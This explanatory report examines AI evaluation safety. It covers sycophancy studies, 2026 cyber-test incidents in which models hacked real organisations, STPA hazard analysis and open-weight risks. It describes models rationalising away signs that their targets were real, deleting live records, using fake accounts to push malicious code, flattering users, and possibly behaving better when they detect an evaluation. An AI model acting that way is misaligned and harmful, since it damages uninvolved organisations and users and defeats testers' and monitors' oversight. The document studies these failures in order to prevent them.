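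In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model ended up about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that judges versions by ratings and return visits would therefore tend to choose the sycophantic one, even though it left users worse off. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment directly on the study but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to an Associated Press report published by ScienceAlert, *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

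Researchers disagree about how much users' preferences are to blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Before any preference training, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of earlier training data probably matter more. Their finding is compatible with OpenAI's account, because they studied where most sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why one update was worse than the last. The preference training they studied also did not use ratings from a live product.

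How much ratings favour agreeable answers also depends on where the ratings come from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers, much of it in cases where the user was right. The results for invalid claims about moral or personal matters varied more. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can vote, preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a collection designed to study diverse values, annotators from five countries preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are probably closer to the Chatbot Arena votes, since they too come from ordinary users without instructions.

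Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with and without a description of the user placed just before the question. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of users worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test that gives the model no information about the user may therefore underestimate how much the model flatters users whose details the product has stored.

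## Cyber tests that reached real organisations in 2026

Testing a model's hacking ability is riskier than testing it for flattery, because the model may attack real computers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model being tested had broken into the computers of at least one outside organisation. Irregular, a contractor, had built the tests as simulations, but some of the machines in them could reach the internet.

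AI companies run cyber tests before releasing a model to find out how much it could help a criminal. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The companies switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because they would conceal what the model can do. Switching them off is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside the exercise.

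### Three companies and one contractor

Anthropic began to check its records in July after OpenAI reported an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes intrusions into three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed. The agents' own aims played a larger part in the Hugging Face attack than in these intrusions. In August, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January. By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

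| Claude model | Outside organisations affected | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, four runs | A company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | A security company, after the model's malicious software ran on 15 outside systems | Explained the signs away in its written reasoning and continued |
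| Internal research model | A company with no connection to the exercise | Concluded that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside parties, after the model was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects. The model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data and, according to the September account, deleted records.

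OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target in one of Irregular's tests. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to CTV News. An unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta would not give NPR (2026) further details of what its model did.

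These disclosures do not establish the total number of victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from several of the contractor's customers attacked the same domain, so the companies may have counted one organisation more than once. The Record noted that the post did not say how many incidents occurred. Irregular also traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The clash of names therefore explains only some of the intrusions, but all of them involved an open internet connection.

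### The parts of the test

A capture-the-flag test is a system in the engineers' sense, and its stated purpose is to measure a model's hacking ability without hurting anyone. The table lists the test's main elements, the outside organisations that became involved, and what went wrong with each.

| Element or party | Role in the test | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Find the flag | Usually treated real systems as simulated, or treated a real company as a permitted target |
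| Task instructions | Describe the exercise | Stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
| Test software | Supply the fictional company and practice machines | One fictional name matched a real domain, and one practice machine shut down during a run |
| Network settings | Isolate the exercise | Left the internet open |
| Irregular's staff | Build and check the test | Thought the fictional name belonged to nobody and did not notice the open connection |
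| Developer's staff | Switch off the filters and review the results | Relied on isolation that they had not checked thoroughly |
| Outside organisations | None, since they had not agreed to take part | Knew nothing about the tests; the two that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusion |

In Leveson's STPA method, a controller's mistaken picture of this kind is a faulty process model, which is a cause of accidents. The errors also reinforced one another. Anthropic's staff thought the network was sealed, so the prompt described it that way, which gave the model a reason to interpret a real company's server as part of the test.

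The testers had drawn the system's boundary around the simulated network. Outside organisations were in the system's environment once the connection was open, but an analyst who thinks a test cannot reach the internet has no reason to consider the organisations on it. Anthropic acknowledged that a test can look low-risk because its scenarios are all fictional.

### Which element failed?

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred on an isolated network, but an open connection is not always a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allows internet access in some tests because real attackers have it, and Irregular argues that some scenarios are unrealistic without it. The greater danger came from combining an open network with a prompt that wrongly described it as closed and a model without its usual filters. Anthropic says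 the filters on its public products would have blocked the attacks, and that a prompt that disclosed the internet access might have changed the model's behaviour.

Each of those choices was defensible if people were right about the others. In a sealed environment, it is reasonable to switch off the filters and accurate to tell the model that it has no internet access. As with Uber's disabled brakes, one protection was missing because people were counting on another. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

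It is harder to judge whether the model followed its instructions. In its prompt, Anthropic told the model to find the flag but did not prescribe a method or a place to look. On that reading, the model followed its instructions in a place they described as a simulation, and the fault lies with whoever wrote them. But Irregular reports that in the scenario with the clashing name, the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. So the instructions neither forbade an attack on the real domain nor directed the model there.

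The testers also could not easily have noticed the problem by reading a few transcripts. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Incidents are hard to detect with monitoring software too, because the record of a hacking test is full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. But a rare event becomes likely when a company repeats a test often enough. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 5,000 runs would have about a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one incident.

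### Why a test needs its own safety analysis

A safety analysis of the finished product would have missed these hazards, because the product has filters and ordinary users, and the test had neither. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation needs separate precautions because it differs from deployment. Testers are looking for abilities that nobody has yet measured, and they may remove safeguards to see them. The protections against real harm must therefore be separate from any safeguards the testers have relaxed.

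Lu also argues that an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, can change its strategy partway through a test when something fails, unlike an ordinary program. It can make a new plan, try another tool or search somewhere else, and testers encourage this by specifying the goal but not the method. If the intended method is blocked, a way out of the test may become useful to the agent, even though nobody has asked it to escape.

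The incident with Anthropic's internal research model fits this description. The model's practice machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured, while the model was still working. The model searched for the missing target and eventually attacked a stranger's systems. The same timer would be harmless in a test of a program that stops when its target disappears.

Anthropic later replayed this run with one change to the instructions, which now let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This is good evidence that the instructions contributed to the attack, although a replay cannot reproduce the original conditions exactly.

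### What better judgement would have changed

Even with a faulty set-up, a more careful model might have noticed that its targets were real and stopped. Anthropic at first gave this little weight, and in July called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It then identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could cause harm).

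The clearest evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5, which could identify real systems from their outputs but rarely did so during its task. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received from the systems it was using, one at a time, and the copies classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

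The researchers also restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, after editing the information in front of them.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | More statements that the target might be real, but no clear change in actions |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
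| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Attacked significantly less often |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the view that the model was merely misinformed. If a false belief had caused the attacks, evidence against that belief should have reduced them. The reminders had a large effect that faded quickly, so a rule at the start of a long task may be a weak safeguard after the model has taken hundreds of actions.

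In July Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the internal research model stopped by itself. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts, so its original restraint may have been partly luck.

Differences between models support the same conclusion. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The set-up was the same, so the difference came from the models. The rates are less certain than the ranking because the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

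Irregular, by contrast, says the attacks on the domain with the clashing name reveal nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a sound argument about ability, but it does not explain why a model that could attack the site chose to do so, which Anthropic examined in its experiments.

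In its own tests, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody at AISI had told the models that they were offline, so a false statement about the network cannot explain these events. OpenAI says the instructions specified the networks that the models could attack and named several systems as off limits. However, the instructions did not say how the models could use the internet, and AISI named this as a possible contributing cause.

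The same article, from late October, reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being evaluated. If they behaved better because they could tell, their good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of what they would do to a real organisation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from that investigation.

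### Repairs to the set-up and to the model

Irregular disabled the affected test and is expanding its manual reviews. It also plans to keep rechecking fictional names, because someone can register a matching domain after a test is built. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers. Meta said it was investigating. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) did not accept the contractor's error as a full explanation and questioned Meta's own containment, monitoring and procedures for authorising weaker safeguards.

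Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must keep the environment offline by default, verify this before every evaluation, and confirm that the challenge can be solved in principle. Prompts must also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the model has no access. If another element fails and leaves a connection open, a model that was told it has no access has a reason to regard what it finds as simulated, but an instruction not to access the internet still applies.

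The company has also added pre-release tests for reckless behaviour and biased reasoning, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. It found that extra alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, reduced biased reasoning, but it could not identify a single root cause.

In Anthropic's trials, new monitoring software that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the model's description of its surroundings can repeat the model's mistake, so it needs independent information about what the network connects to.

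## STPA: a hazard analysis of the whole system

The staff who ran the 2026 cyber tests had a wrong picture of their own network. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such errors on paper, before they cause an accident. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that could cause them. (This John Thomas is an engineer at MIT, not the INCOSE president of the same name.)

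Older methods mostly look for parts that fail. STPA treats safety as a property of the whole system, so it also covers accidents in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, which worked as designed, and nobody could drive the rental cars off in port.

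### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths, injuries, lost money, leaked data or a damaged reputation. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can control whether it happens, though they cannot control the wind that would carry the material towards a city. A hazard must describe the whole system. "Brake failure" names only one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from it may overlook the others.

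In a hypothetical example, a building firm uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The assistant consists of a language model, which the firm rents from a developer, and payment software that connects the model to the firm's email and bank account. The model reads each invoice, compares it with the firm's orders and prepares a payment. The assistant sends payments of up to £500 by itself, but an employee must approve larger ones. An administrator sets the limit and can suspend the assistant.

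The firm wants to avoid two losses: losing money, and losing a supplier who is tired of waiting for it. There are two corresponding hazards:

- **Wrong payment:** the firm has paid money that it did not owe to the recipient.
- **Late payment:** the due date has passed and the firm has not paid.

A wrong payment becomes a loss only in some environments, such as when it goes to a fraudster who keeps the money rather than an honest recipient who returns it. Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. Here, the first constraint is that the firm must pay only what it owes, and only to those it owes.

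The second step is to draw the control structure. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. The diagram places controllers with more authority higher up, and the table lists them in the same order.

| Controller | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Releases, updates and withdraws versions of the model | Usage figures and customers' complaints |
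| Administrator | Sets the £500 limit; suspends and restarts the assistant | A monthly bank statement |
| Approving employee | Approves or rejects larger payments | A summary of each invoice, written by the model |
| Assistant | Sends payments | Invoices, orders and the bank's confirmations |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can make some flaws obvious, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe action. In this firm, the employee checks the model's work by reading the model's own summary. The administrator may not learn of a wrong payment for a month, and the developer may never learn of it. The diagram shows only that a channel for commands or feedback exists, not whether anyone obeys the commands or whether the feedback is true.

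### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Analysts must state the context because whether an action such as sending a payment is safe depends on who is owed what. For each control action, they consider whether the controller could cause a hazard by not giving it, by giving it, by giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if the action has a duration, by stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

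The table gives one unsafe action of each type. In this example, testing the model means giving it sample invoices and checking what it does with them.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Would a test of the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The administrator does not suspend the assistant while it is paying forged invoices | Wrong payment | No |
| Given when unsafe | The employee approves a payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier | Wrong payment | No |
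| Wrong time or order | The assistant sends a payment again before the bank has reported on the first attempt | Wrong payment | Only if the test includes a slow bank |
| Stopped too soon | The developer stops offering the old version of the model before the firm has tested the new one | Wrong or late payment | No |

A full analysis would have many more rows, and testing the model would reveal some of them. For example, the assistant might send £450 to a fraudster without asking anyone. Analysts can use STPA to show that this could happen, but they need to test the model to find out how often it accepts a forged invoice.

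Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it does give can be wrong only in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof covers only the types of error, not the contexts in which they occur. An analyst who didn't know about invoice fraud could work through all four types and still not write the second row.

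STPA is a worst-case method, so analysts list an unsafe action even when a safeguard should catch it. This rule could have helped Uber and the cyber testers, who had counted on other safeguards.

### Two scenarios and the requirements that follow

In the fourth step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule or received a bad command from another controller. Its process model may also have been wrong, like the cyber testers' belief that the network was sealed. A process model can be wrong because feedback was false, arrived late or never arrived, because the controller misread it, or because the designers never provided for it.

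The employee could mistakenly approve a payment if a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a real timber supplier, for a real order, but with a new account number. The model matches the invoice to the order and writes a summary with the correct supplier name, order number and amount. The approval screen has no space for an account number, so the employee assumes that the money is going to the usual account and approves the payment.

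Testing the model with forged invoices might reveal that it often accepts new account numbers, but not that the employee has no way of noticing them. A better model might mention the new number in its notes, but the employee still would not see it if the payment software copied only the name, order number and amount to the screen.

The repeated payment has a different cause. On a busy day, the bank takes two minutes to confirm a payment of £400. The payment software waits 30 seconds, then reports to the model that the payment has failed. The model sends it again, and both payments go through. The model acted correctly given the report it received. A tester whose simulated bank always confirmed payments at once would never see the problem. Even a tester who included a "payment failed" message would probably mark the second attempt as correct, unless the test also counted the money leaving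 the account.

Analysts must also consider how a command can fail after a controller gives it. For example, the administrator might suspend the assistant in time, but the bank might still make payments the assistant had scheduled for the next day.

The analysts then write requirements to prevent these scenarios and the other unsafe actions.

| Safety requirement | Who must meet it | Would a test of the model show the need for it? |
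|---|---|---|
| The approval screen shows the account number from the payment order and marks any change | Maker of the payment software | No |
| Before paying a new account, staff call the supplier on a number already on file | Approving employee | Partly, by showing how often the model accepts forged details |
| The software distinguishes "no answer yet" from "refused" and blocks a second payment for the same invoice | Maker of the payment software | Only if the test includes a slow bank |
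| The administrator gets an alert on the day that the assistant first pays a new account | Maker of the payment software | No |
| Suspending the assistant also cancels its scheduled payments | Maker of the payment software | No |
| The developer gives notice before withdrawing a version, and the firm tests the replacement first | Developer and administrator | No |

None of these requirements involves improving the model. The example is invented, so it is not evidence of how common such faults are, but it shows why a firm that tested only the model would have little reason to write most of these requirements.

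### STPA applied to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made the case for applying the lessons of system safety, STPA among them, to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He and two colleagues at McGill University then tried the method on real projects. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed three systems that differ in both their technology and the part that people play:

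- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies;
- a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human decision each time;
- text-to-image generators that artists use to draw storyboards for videos.

They found that the four steps carry over to AI but need adapting. Analysts can read the weights of a linear regression, but they can't trace how an image generator arrives at a picture, and its developers may not know everything it can produce. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Everyone regards a plane crash as a loss, but an artist and a software company may not agree on whether an image generator has harmed anyone. STPA can partly accommodate this disagreement, because a loss can involve anything a stakeholder values, but somebody still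 has to decide which stakeholders to ask.

Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They say it helps analysts detect hazards that build up from several separate problems, explicitly consider social causes, trace each harm to someone able to reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards after release. The payment firm's list of requirements, which names a responsible party in every row, is a simple example of tracing harms in this way. The evidence for these benefits comes mainly from the researchers' own experience with the three cases. It suggests the method is workable for quite different kinds of AI, but it does not measure how much harm the method prevents.

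*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that the safety frameworks published by companies building the most capable general-purpose models mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but do not describe a systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius argues that without one, a company cannot be very confident that it has found every important hazard.

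Mylius tried the method on a published plan for supervising an AI agent inside an AI company. The analysis covers the agent's deployment but not the tests before it. Mylius lists six losses and mentions 18 hazards, but follows only one of each through to the end and develops scenarios for four unsafe actions. Even so, the analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes that the plan had not made explicit.

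That result is modest, since the plan's writers had not meant it to be exhaustive. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. The paper's argument that STPA complements tests of the model is convincing. If a system is safe only as long as the model lacks some ability, analysts can use the control structure to identify that ability, and testers can then measure it.

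### Choosing the boundary in practice

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". They suggest including the parts that the system's designers have some control over, which puts the approval screen inside the payment firm's system and the fraudster outside it. This rule is their practical answer to the objection that analysts can get whatever result they like by moving the boundary.

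The rule is less clear about the developer. A small building firm cannot tell an AI company when to update its model, but it can choose between suppliers and read the contract before signing. If the firm's analysts leave the developer out, they will also leave the withdrawn version out of their table of unsafe actions and omit the requirement for notice. STPA does not prevent that mistake, but it requires the analysts to write the boundary down, so a reader can see who is missing and object.

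The choice of boundary also affects how researchers classify safety measures. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 11 countries, separates designing a system from controlling it afterwards. It acknowledges that the two overlap because people count different things as part of the system. One of its examples is a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Someone who draws the boundary around the language model will see the filter as an outside addition, while someone who draws it more widely will see the filter as part of the product.

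These disagreements are manageable if everyone states where they draw the system's boundary, but developers do not always do so. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case had to build their own model of the system because the company's paper did not provide one. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, so two reviewers could have assessed different systems.

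### Models that change after the analysis

A system may change even if its boundary was drawn well. Aircraft makers freeze their software after certification, so the safety evidence still applies to the software that flies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies that use AI cannot do this, because they depend on another company's model, which its owner may update without notice.

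Suppose the payment firm's old model rejected any invoice without an order number, whereas the new one searches for a similar order. Some suppliers will be paid sooner, but the firm will also pay some fraudulent invoices. The firm has changed nothing, but its analysis still describes the old assistant. If the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version, the firm can postpone the problem until the developer withdraws that version.

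Lee and colleagues conclude that companies must keep renewing their evidence as the system changes. A control structure can reduce this work because, as Mylius notes, it helps analysts see which control actions a change affects. The payment firm would have to repeat its tests with forged invoices, but it could keep the rule that blocks a second payment for the same invoice, because the payment software enforces that rule whichever model is running. This is a practical reason to put safeguards outside a model that someone else controls.

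### Effort, probabilities and older methods

STPA takes work. The payment firm's control structure contains nine control actions, and checking each for four types of error means answering 36 questions before writing any scenarios. Real cases take much longer. For the insulin project, Rismani met monthly with two researchers for eight months, and for the image generators she conducted eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Beginners can also get stuck at the scenario stage. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure to guide them and help reviewers find gaps.

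Mylius replies that companies can begin with the losses that matter most, reuse parts of an analysis for other products and perhaps give some of the work to language models. To show that a modest effort can be worthwhile, Mylius cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That estimate relies on hindsight, and Thomas, who has a stake in the method's reputation, co-wrote the report on the pilot. A 20-person building firm could not spare two engineers and would have to rely on the maker of its payment software to do the analysis once for all customers.

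STPA doesn't provide probabilities, so a manager who receives a long list of scenarios can't tell from it which are likely. Leveson and Thomas answer that failure probabilities suit parts that break at random, and that software and people don't behave that way. The duplicate payment, for example, would occur whenever the bank was slow enough. Precise figures can also make people overconfident. The maker of an aircraft battery had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Mylius adds that there is little data on severe harm from advanced AI.

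This reply is stronger for rare disasters than for everyday errors. The payment firm could put 1,000 forged invoices through the assistant, count how many it paid, and use the result to help set the £500 limit. STPA allows such a count. Analysts can also rank their scenarios by severity, because the method links every unsafe action to the losses it could cause.

Some older methods give numbers. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects up to the whole system. In one version, they rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then multiply the ratings to get a priority score between 1 and 125. The score helps engineers set priorities, but it is a product of three judgements, not a measured probability.

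Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with FMEA and similar methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent researchers have reached more mixed conclusions. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman et al. studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. They found 14 inadequate control commands in the first stage of an STPA, with what they called a moderate level of effort. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) later applied FMEA to the same system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* and concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results".

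The comparison covers one system, and its researchers call it qualitative. Sulaman took part in both studies, so what he learned from the STPA may have helped with the FMEA. The team also used a broad form of FMEA that included software defects and interface errors between components, which probably narrowed the gap. Another study, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function of a system failed. The evidence therefore supports STPA as a good method for software-heavy systems, but doesn't show that it always finds more than other methods.

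The choice of method probably matters more for some faults than for others. Engineers using FMEA on the payment assistant could well find the duplicate payment, because a late confirmation from the bank is an easy failure to list. They would be more likely to miss the forged invoice, because the approval screen shows what its designers intended.

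## Open-weight models: the case for analysing the model

The payment firm in the STPA example depended on a developer who could change or withdraw its model. The firm could avoid that risk by downloading and running an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. But then the developer could not repair the firm's copy, and would not know if a fraudster was running another copy.

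### What the developer no longer controls

A company that publishes a model's weights determines one element of many future systems. Other people decide what each system is for, who operates it, and which filters, tools and instructions surround the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a closed model, which people can use only through a service that the developer or a partner controls.

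| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | The provider runs them | Anyone with a copy can switch them off |
| Changes to the weights | The provider controls them | Anyone with the skill and computing power can make them |
| Faults found after release | The provider can patch or withdraw the model | Existing copies stay in use until their owners replace them |
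| Misuse | The provider can monitor use and close accounts | Nobody can monitor all the copies |
| Supply chain | Fairly centralised | Often several parties in different countries, each modifying the model and passing it on |

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025 that later had more than 3 million downloads a month.

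Openness has safety benefits too, because outsiders can examine the model. For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the best available. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. A capability that worries the developer of a closed model may therefore soon be available in an open model without that developer's safeguards.

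### The context a model cannot see

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining a model alone. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the criminal never has to show the model. To reliably refuse to write such emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all.

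This argument holds even if the model has no flaw. Developers may learn to stop criminals from tricking models into breaking their rules, but a model can write a phishing email without breaking any. A propagandist can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They also argue that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, and that the hard steps take place in a laboratory.

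Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where the harm would occur, as with email scanners, which can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. They still want experts to attack models before release, but mainly to learn what criminals will soon be able to do. They also suggest that open and closed releases may differ little in safety, although they acknowledge that the provider of a closed model can monitor queries and trace misuse afterwards.

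Their claim is narrower than their title, since it mainly concerns misuse and, they say, applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on its legal or medical advice. They also exempt output that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine whether anyone consented. They added that refusing all requests for nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write emails.

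That correction leads to a strong argument for the other side. A model can refuse a whole category of requests without information about their context. The developer only has to judge that the harm prevented outweighs the legitimate uses lost, as it will for some capabilities but not others.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

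The two essays use "model property" in different senses. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can tell from the model alone that it is safe, while O'Keefe asks whether the model is sometimes the best place to intervene. Both can be right. For example, whether brake pads are good enough depends on the car's weight and speed, but if the pads crumble, the remedy is better pads. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that work on models has some value, and O'Keefe accepts that many safeguards belong elsewhere. They disagree about how often the model is the right place to intervene. It is probably the right place more often for open-weight models, because the weights are the only element that the developer can be sure will reach every user.

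### Faults that travel with the weights

If 1,000 companies build products on one model, every product starts with that model's faults. Sharing a model also makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the products used 1,000 different models, each of which gave wrong answers to a different 1 per cent of medical questions. A patient who got a wrong answer from one product could find the right one in another. If all the products use the same model, they may all repeat the same mistake, so checking a second product would be of little help.

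Researchers call this reliance on a shared model algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures happen together. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against assuming that shared algorithms are dangerous because monocultures in farming are. It doubts that shared algorithms make the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere, but gives more weight to the objection that separate algorithms together use more information. A shared model also helps safety work, because a repair made before release reaches every product built on it.

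The companies that deploy a model may not be able to make up for its faults. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the documents published with these models concentrate on performance rather than safety. Usage policies are often missing or non-binding, and licences frequently conflict with the stated restrictions. A small firm may therefore not know which safeguards it needs to add. It can also weaken the existing ones by accident, since fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model) can erode safeguards even when the new data are harmless, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models also exist in versions that people have deliberately fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

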